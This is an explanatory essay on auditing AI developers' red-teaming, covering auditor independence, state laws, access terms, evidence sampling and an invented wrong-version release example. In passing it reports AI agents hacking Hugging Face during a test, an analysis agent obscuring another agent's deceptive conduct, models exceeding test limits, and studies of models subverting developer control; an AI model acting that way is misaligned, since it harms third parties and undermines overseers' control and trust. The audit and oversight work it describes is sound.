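An auditor who has worked beside the same safety team for years may accept an explanation that a newcomer would question. Better access can make this worse, because auditors who work on site see more but also make friends with the staff. Anthropic recently agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI agents, what it called "employee-like access", including office space. Accounting firms deal with the problem of familiarity by rotating senior staff, though they lose some of the knowledge that those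 people have built up.

The last threat to independence is pressure, which accountants call intimidation. A developer can threaten to replace the auditor, sue it or withdraw its access. The pressure can also be unspoken, if the auditor already knows that a harsh report will end the relationship.

### Rules in Illinois and California

The Illinois audit law, SB 315, deals mainly with self-interest. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor's report must list the people involved, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts its staff have.

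The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers shares held by one member of the audit team or free use of the developer's models. The developer also chooses the auditor every year, so it can favor lenient firms when rehiring, even if it pays every firm the same fee. The audit provisions do not limit how many years a firm may serve or explicitly ban it from reviewing its own work. They do require audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may partly address these omissions.

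California addresses more of the threats but does not require developers to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 regulates anyone who offers a "covered" audit, meaning an audit of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. These auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029. An executive order has since moved the registry's opening forward to 2027.

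A law firm's summary on Mondaq sets out the main independence rules. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of that audit. A former head of red teaming would therefore have to wait a year before auditing their former team. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because their own profession regulates them.

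There is less protection against an auditor who wants to join the developer. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a ban on auditors seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. Earlier drafts would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final version's digest does not mention this. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to please it, even if they never discuss a job during the audit.

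SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors, beyond a place on the register. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can manage conflicts of interest and does not depend on the company it assesses in its operations or management. A designated organisation may charge that company market rates if payment does not depend on the results. It must report changes in its funding sources every year, and the agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation.

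Neither California law mentions red teaming. If a developer promises red teaming in the safety framework that state law requires it to follow, an audit of that promise would probably count as a covered audit. An audit of a looser promise on the company's website might fall outside the rules. SB 813 also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. This gives developers a reason to commission audits, and perhaps to prefer auditors whose findings are unlikely to hurt their case.

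Outside evaluators have also tried to set rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to. An auditor can use AEF-1 to judge the terms outside red-teamers worked under, and can state whether its own engagement met the same conditions. The standard is voluntary, however, and evaluators who need access may find it hard to turn down a developer that offers less than it requires.

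### Competence

An auditor needs the expertise to judge red teaming as well as independence from the developer. The work requires people who can read attack logs, understand how a model's configuration affects its behaviour, check statistics and follow an audit trail. Auditing a claim about biological weapons also requires someone who knows enough biology to judge whether an answer would have been dangerous. Few individuals can do all of this, so the auditor should name its team members and say who covered each area.

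SB 315 requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a firm might meet the experience requirement by having hired such an expert for an earlier job, even if that person never works on this audit. Registration under AB 1405 discloses an auditor's certifications and procedures but does not seem to involve any test of skill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly for this reason. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports. This is a fair objection to treating registration as a sign of quality, but a weaker one to having a registry, which at least lets the public see who the auditors are and gives people a place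 to report misconduct.

Competence and independence can also conflict, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developers. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff in order to follow increasingly complex safety arguments. Auditors who hire from those companies gain knowledge but may also acquire conflicts of interest. A 12-month separation from the former employer removes the most direct conflict but not friendships, and shares in the company can remain a problem for much longer.

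Using an audited company's AI model to analyze the evidence can also weaken an auditor's independence. METR's investigators had so much material from a 2026 incident at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the investigators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, though the investigators found no specific evidence that this was intentional. An auditor can reduce these risks by having people read a sample of the evidence and by repeating the analysis with another company's model.

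### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

The best evidence that payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative with 473 plants.

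The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The researchers used independent measurements at plants in both groups to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution.

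Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangements made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

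The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much a central fund would achieve if companies still chose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to check than red teaming, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, while competent graders may disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful. Large AI developers and their auditors face more publicity than a factory in Gujarat, which may discourage outright falsification. But publicity does little to prevent biased judgements, such as calling a serious gap in testing minor, and a friendly auditor has more room to be lenient in these judgements than in reporting a number.

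Repeating some of the checks would carry over well to audits of red-teaming. A second auditor could regrade a random sample of the responses that the first auditor examined, or again trace 10 of the hypothetical developer's 120 findings to their fixes. The first auditor would not know in advance which items would be rechecked. This would help however the auditor is paid, because a lenient auditor would face a real risk of being caught.

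### Refusing payment

METR takes a stricter approach than either state requires. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a software company, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR employees and a contractor then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit to run its experiments. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general account of its scope and terms. It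 also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen.

METR was investigating an incident rather than auditing red teaming, but the same pressures would affect an audit. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Critics on LessWrong argued that an investigator who needs OpenAI's permission to come back cannot be truly independent. They have a point about the incentive, but the report contains many details that were embarrassing for OpenAI, including an estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack.

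METR had been similarly open about an earlier pilot, in which it assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR required a fairly strong reason before contesting a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful auditor might well leave out such claims anyway, but the decision is harder to trust when the auditor also wants to preserve its relationship with the companies.

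Even so, these terms were better than those of METR's first projects. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also says that nobody should call this work an audit. In the 2026 pilot, the companies had no right to approve the final report as a whole. The right to publish and the right to return can matter as much as the fee, so an auditor's contract should settle both before the work begins.

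### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak said it had objected to how he communicated with METR. Both said they had not received details. Balesni called the reasons a pretext, and all three denied sharing confidential information.

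OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied punishing them for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public statement, it also said it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

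*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor on METR's investigation. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

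The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an employee can both raise valid safety concerns and break a confidentiality rule. But Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders, and this could happen even if every dismissal was justified. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot easily tell what is safe to say to an auditor.

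Korbak has called for clear rules on contact between staff and auditors. The developer and the auditor could agree on these in writing before the audit starts. The rules would list the approved channels, the categories of information that staff may share, and who can answer questions about difficult cases. The developer would tell its staff that it will not punish them for answering the auditor within those rules. The auditor should be able to interview people privately and should ask about any disciplinary action connected with the audit. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to retaliate against employees for specified whistleblowing, but this provision does not protect a developer's staff from retaliation by the developer.

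### Who should pay and who should choose

The practical case for developer-paid auditors is strong. Developers create the need for audits and can afford them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too limited to support a large system of outside assessments. METR has to match the pay of AI companies, which suggests how expensive the work can be. Companies also pay for audits of their accounts. Refusing a fee would not have ended METR's dependence on access.

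Financial auditors work under licensing rules and regulators who inspect their audits, but AI auditors have little of this so far. The Gujarat results are therefore a serious warning about letting companies both choose and pay their auditors. A developer could reduce the danger by having a board committee appoint the auditor for three years at a fixed fee, with a duty to publish the reasons for any early dismissal. The auditor would then have less to fear from writing one bad report. However, it could also grow too familiar with the developer over three years, and it may worry about renewal as the term ends.

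Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no single company funds a particular assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund by recruiting the founding members and providing the first money. This may be the quickest way to begin, but it would leave the companies with collective influence over the fund. They could agree to keep it small or avoid assessors who had criticised several of them. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies a good deal of discretion. A compulsory levy and a board without a developer majority would address much of the concern about company influence, but would probably require legislation. A fund would also do little for independence if each company could still pick its own auditor.

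A regulator or another third party, rather than the developer, could commission the auditor. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, already allows this. For audits of AI developers, a public agency could keep a list of qualified firms, remove those with conflicts of interest and draw one at random each time. The auditor then could not win its next job by pleasing the developer.

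The main difficulty with having an agency assign auditors at random is the shortage of qualified firms. If only four could audit red teaming for biological weapons and two of them had advised the developer, the draw would be between the other two. Drawing from a longer list might produce a firm that understood accounts but not attack logs. Developers would also have to open their most sensitive systems to a firm they had not chosen, and the agency could come under political pressure to favour or punish particular companies. European rules for testing banks' cyber-defences are less drastic. They let some banks use their own testers but require outside ones at set intervals.

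SB 315 requires the developer to retain the auditor, so Illinois would probably have to change the law before an agency could appoint one. A developer could still volunteer to hire whichever qualified firm an outside body selected. It could also pay the full fee into an account held by that body before the audit began, so that it could not withhold payment if the report was unfavourable.

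## Access, types of evidence and sampling

Even an auditor with no ties to the developer has to decide which evidence to trust. The invented developer claims that it red-teamed the final version of the model, frozen for release, for each of its 12 releases. To check this, the auditor could ask the testers, read their reports, watch an exercise, compare records from separate systems or repeat some of the tests. The table lists these kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger kinds rely less on the developer's word but usually require more access.

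| Evidence | Access it needs | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | Private interviews with the testers and the people who froze the model | Which version the testers believed they were attacking | Whether they were right |
| Reading documents | Exercise reports, sign-offs and the written procedure | The developer recorded the final version's code | Whether somebody copied the code from a template or added it later |
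| Watching an exercise | A seat beside the testers | The team attacked the right version that day | What happened in exercises that no outsider watched |
| Comparing independent records | Raw logs from the testing, model-serving and release systems | The attacks reached the version that customers later received | Whether the attacks were any good |
| Repeating a test | The tested version, the exact prompts and settings, and the grading rules | The reported result holds for that version | Whether the developer ran the test on it before release |

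Repeating a test is the best way to check its result, but comparing records is a stronger check on a claim about which version the team attacked. If the final version behaves much like the one before it, the auditor will get similar figures from a repeat test whichever one the developer tested.

The auditor would start with the version code in the red team's report. The serving system, which passes prompts to the model, should have logged which version answered each of the testers' prompts and when. The release system should show which version went to customers. If the report names the final version but the serving log shows that the testers' account was still connected to the previous one, the report is wrong, even if the testers wrote it in good faith. If all three records agree, the claim could be false only if the same error got into all of them or somebody altered them. The auditor should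 check where each record gets its version code, because three records that copy it from one settings file are only one piece of evidence.

A matching code may also cover only the model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer keeps the same model but changes its instructions, filters, tools or monitoring thresholds. The auditor therefore also needs the settings used in the test and in the release.

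Repeating tests is more useful for checking published results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the industry's account of its own practice, reports that repeated tests can expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in wording. But outsiders need a nearly identical model and complete notes on the original test, which are often hard to get, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

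To check some claims, an auditor also needs access to a version of the model without its safeguards. If a system blocks 95 per cent of attacks, an auditor cannot tell from that figure whether the model refused or a filter caught the answer. Running the same attacks with the filter switched off would show which ones the model refuses without it. An auditor should not request this version to establish which model the red team attacked, because it is not needed for that.

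Even solid proof that the developer tested the final version of a model would not cover risks that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. An auditor who confirms that the developer tested the final version should say that this finding covers only the released version.

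### Four levels of assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its reader. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link that confidence to the auditor's time and access.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompting several versions with filters on or off, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | "We found no evidence of this danger in three weeks of testing" | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
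| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, samples of test logs, records of release decisions, interviews across the company, the model without safeguards | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule" | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any process or decision | "The company ran no undisclosed training above the agreed size" | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
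| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to evade us" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit of whether a developer followed its red-teaming procedure needs roughly AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and so cannot detect the gaps between documents and practice that such an audit looks for. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch a company that publishes only its favourable results, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. For the invented developer, an AAL-2 auditor could report that the red team attacked the final version in the exercises examined, but could not rule out a carefully hidden exercise with bad results.

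Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year with some investment, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would probably do such audits, so they know the practical difficulties but would also benefit from demand for the work.

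### What access auditors can expect

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will give auditors a legal right to access all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, which can restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove material, and require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises.

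Raw test logs would probably count as necessary materials if the framework promises red teaming. "Materials" less clearly includes talking to a tester or running the model, and the Act mentions neither. A ban on copying could also prevent an auditor from loading logs into its own software, which would make comparing thousands of entries much slower. The auditor's report must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor saw logs or only summaries.

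Elsewhere, access depends on the developer's agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers. The Frontier Model Forum favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). It also acknowledges that a document review shows how a safeguard should work rather than how it performs under stress.

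OpenAI promised independent evaluators more access after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the work, the four organisations can use saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, test data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

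Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the company's control of them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits them to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or would risk security or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

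Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee told Apollo that the red team had attacked the wrong version, Apollo could check this against the serving logs and publish the result. If it had no access to the logs, it might have to leave the allegation out.

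METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its work is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

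Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning and review selected tests and many transcripts, but that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions and has barred publication of results about models it uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

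The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Two of the agreements come close to red teaming. Apollo will assess a claim that strong evaluations and red teaming do not provoke subversion, and Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of existing tests. Neither task would establish whether OpenAI followed its procedure for a particular release.

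In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticised the different terms given to each assessor.

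By early December Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest such run, and that Apollo could ask for more. In a memo, Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

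Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A shared log with the date of each request, the reply and the reason for any refusal would make such disputes easier to settle. Transluce plans to publish a similar record of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

### Security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's filters or account monitoring. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Attackers can also use transcripts of successful attacks as instructions, and each additional outsider who holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

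A model with weakened safeguards can also be dangerous during the test itself. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models acted beyond a test's intended limits. It attributed the incidents to both the models' growing abilities and the way the tests were set up and controlled. It added that some outside tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

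These are reasons to control how an auditor sees the evidence, but they seldom justify withholding it completely. The auditor can work on the developer's premises and computers, as Apollo and Transluce have agreed to do. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR has had trouble with unreliable analysis agents, which is a reason to check such summaries against the originals.

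An auditor can often check a claim without seeing the sensitive part of a record. To check which version the team attacked, it needs only times, account names and version codes, so the developer can hide the prompts and answers. The developer can also calculate a cryptographic hash for each version of the model, which is a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the model's files. If the auditor watches this calculation for the tested and released versions, it can compare them without receiving the weights. A developer would therefore struggle to justify withholding evidence of which version was tested on security grounds.

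Regrading answers about biological weapons is harder, because the auditor has to read the dangerous text. A biologist on the audit team could do this on site and take away only the grades. But if nobody can keep copies, a second auditor cannot easily recheck the work. The developer could store the auditor's working papers under seal on its premises and open them only for an authorised review. If any working papers reach the state authorities, SB 315 exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

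### How many records to examine

Tracing one exercise through three systems takes time, so the auditor may want to examine only some of the hypothetical developer's 240 records. Suppose the developer's procedure requires every record to name the model version that the team attacked. A record counts as a deviation if the serving log shows a different version. The auditor draws 59 records at random and finds no deviations.

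If 5 per cent of all records were wrong, each record drawn would have a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 59 correct records in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. Because this is below 0.05, an auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 59 can say with 95 per cent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 per cent. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, because the chance would be 0.051. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample of 59 would be free of errors less than one time in 20.

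One deviation changes the result considerably. The upper limit is now the rate p at which the chance of finding no more than one deviation falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05

With one deviation, or 1.7 per cent of the sample, the upper limit on the true rate is about 7.8 per cent, so the auditor can no longer say that the rate is below 5 per cent. To allow for one deviation and still support that statement, the auditor would need 93 records. The auditor should choose the sample size before starting, because extending a sample until the result looks acceptable increases the chance of clearing a careless developer.

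These calculations treat the 240 records as an unlimited population, but the auditor has already examined almost a quarter of them, so the remaining uncertainty concerns only the other 181. The finite-population correction adjusts for this. For an ordinary margin of error, it multiplies the standard error by √((240 − 59)/(240 − 1)), or about 0.87.

When the auditor is counting a few deviations, it is better to calculate the chances exactly. A 5 per cent rate would mean 12 wrong records among the 240. The chance that a sample of 59 would miss all 12 is about 3.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent in the simpler calculation. A clean sample of 52 would be enough to keep that chance below 5 per cent. If all 59 records are clean, the auditor can put the upper limit at 10 wrong records among the 240, or 4.2 per cent. With one deviation, the limit is 16 records, or 6.7 per cent.

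The auditor should examine all 12 release decisions. A 5 per cent error rate may be tolerable in routine records, but a single improper release could expose every customer to a dangerous model. If one of the 12 was improper, an auditor who examined six at random would have a 50 per cent chance of missing it, and one who examined 11 would still have an 8 per cent chance.

Random sampling can also miss rare problems among the exercises. The auditor found the two exercises that left a risk area without an independent test only by checking every tester's name. A random sample of 59 would have had a 57 per cent chance of missing both. A computer can compare names quickly, so the auditor should check them in every record and use sampling only for slower work such as tracing logs.

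The auditor must also draw the sample itself. If the developer drew it and 24 of the 240 records were wrong, the developer could choose all 59 from the 216 correct ones, and the calculation above would not apply. After checking the list of exercises against invoices and calendars, the auditor should make no further changes to it. The auditor should then pick the records with a random-number generator and keep its starting value so that another auditor can reproduce the draw. It should request the records at short notice so that nobody has time to tidy them.

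A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. METR can choose transcripts at random from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, but would learn little from them about the company's other runs. If a sampled record is missing, the auditor should not replace it with the next one available, because the developer could then improve its result by losing the worst records. The auditor should count the missing record as a deviation unless other evidence, such as the serving log, shows which version the team attacked.

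## Reconstructing the tests from their records

After choosing which exercises to examine, an auditor has to establish what happened in each one. Some of the testers may have left the company, and the others may remember the exercise mainly through the report they wrote. The auditor therefore relies on records made during the exercise, and compares them with what the developer later told its managers and the public.

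### The records a complete exercise leaves

The table lists the records an auditor should expect and what to compare each one with.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | What the team intended to test before it saw any results | The file's edit history |
| Threat description | Which attacker and which harm the testers had in mind | The prompts they sent |
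| Model version and settings | Which system answered the prompts | The serving log and the release system |
| Safeguards switched on | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer | The log of what the filter processed |
| Testers' names and hours | Who did the work, and how much | Invoices, calendars and log-ins |
| Full transcripts | What the testers tried and how the model replied | The number of prompts in the serving log |
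| Judging rules | What counted as a success | A sample of graded answers |
| Severity decisions | How serious the team thought each finding was | Earlier ratings of the same finding |
| Exclusions | Which attempts the team left out, and why | The gap between attempts logged and attempts reported |
| Sign-offs | Who accepted the results, and when | The dates of the last transcript and the release |

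Transcripts are the most important records, because an auditor can recover much of the other information from them. A usable set contains every prompt and answer in order, with times, account names and any use of tools such as a web browser. It also contains the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The set needs to include failed attacks as well as the team's best ones, because an auditor can't calculate a success rate without the failures.

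The record also needs to include the test's settings, because they can greatly change the result. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the infrastructure around it during a hacking task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the test used ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

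The records need dates for the rules used to judge attempts and for any decision to exclude an attempt. A team can reasonably decide at any time to drop attempts that ended in a server crash. But if it dropped attempts because they were "unrealistic", the auditor needs to know whether the team wrote that rule before or after seeing which attempts had worked.

### From the system card to the logs, and from the logs to the card

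Suppose a developer's system card states that, before release, 12 of 400 attempts to get help with cyberattacks from the final model succeeded. The auditor asks the card's writer for the spreadsheet or script that produced these figures, traces them back to the graded responses and then to the raw transcripts, and recounts the attempts and successes. It also uses the serving log and the release date to check that the attempts were made on the final model and before release.

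Tracing published statements back to the test records can expose a false or careless statement, but not an exercise that the developer never mentioned. The auditor therefore also takes some successful attacks from the raw logs and looks for each one in the exercise report, the list of findings, the summary that went to the people who approved the release, and the system card. Accountants check a company's books in both directions for the same reason. They trace recorded sales back to invoices to find sales that never took place, and trace unpaid bills forward into the accounts to find debts that the company left out.

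The forward check should start from the serving log, since the red team's folder may already be missing unfavorable runs. A system card need not list every successful attack, so the auditor has to judge whether leaving one out would mislead readers about how the model behaves.

The people who approve a release can see confidential material, so there is less excuse for keeping a serious result from them. The auditor needs the exact document they received and the date they received it. If someone revised that document after the approval meeting, the new version is not evidence of what the approvers knew at the time.

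### A release with the wrong version

The records of the invented developer's only cyberattack exercise for the seventh release give the following history, arranged by date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 18 February | A manager approves a plan for 400 attempts on the final version | Plan and its edit history |
| Monday 2 March | Three testers start work, at 50 attempts a day, on a version called 7A | Transcripts and serving log |
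| Thursday 5 March | The developer freezes a newer version, 7B, for release | Release system |
| Monday 9 March, evening | An engineer moves the testers' account from 7A to 7B | Account settings log |
| Wednesday 11 March | The testers finish and report 400 attempts on 7B, with 12 successes | Exercise report |
| Friday 13 March | A product manager lowers one finding from critical to high | Findings database |
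| Monday 16 March | The release committee approves 7B | Minutes and attached summary |
| Thursday 26 March | The developer releases 7B and publishes the system card | Release system |

Only the last 100 of the testers' 400 attempts reached version 7B, the version that customers received. The testers made the first 150 before 7B existed, and another 150 between 5 and 9 March, while their account was still connected to 7A. An auditor who read only the exercise report would probably pass the exercise, because the report contains the right code for the final version and the testing ended 11 working days before release, one more than the procedure requires.

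Splitting the results by version changes them considerably.

| Version | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7A, never released | 300 | 3 | 1 per cent |
| 7B, released | 100 | 9 | 9 per cent |
| Both together, as published | 400 | 12 | 3 per cent |

The testers had six days of practice before they reached 7B and may have saved their best ideas for the end, so the auditor should not conclude that 7B is nine times easier to attack. The testers could rerun the first 300 prompts on 7B, though attacks adapted to 7A's replies might not suit the newer model. Customers would learn more about the product they are using, but the rerun would not make the original exercise compliant.

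The manager had approved a plan for 400 attempts on the final version, but the team made 100. The developer might argue that two days of attacks on that version met its version criterion, but the shortfall makes this hard to accept. The auditor would record a deviation and report that the sentence in the system card is inaccurate.

There may be an innocent explanation. A tester filling in the report on 11 March could have copied the version code from the account settings, which by then showed 7B. But there was also a reason not to check carefully. Repeating 300 attempts at 50 a day from 12 March would have taken until 19 March, and the 10-day rule would then have delayed the release by a week, to 2 April.

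In the forward check, the auditor finds all nine successes against 7B in the exercise report, but only the combined figure of 3 per cent in the committee's summary. One of the nine was the finding that the product manager downgraded on 13 March without recording a reason. When the committee met three days later, its papers listed no unresolved critical findings. The auditor would ask the product manager for the reason for the downgrade and the tester for the reason for the original rating, and would compare both with the written definition of "critical".

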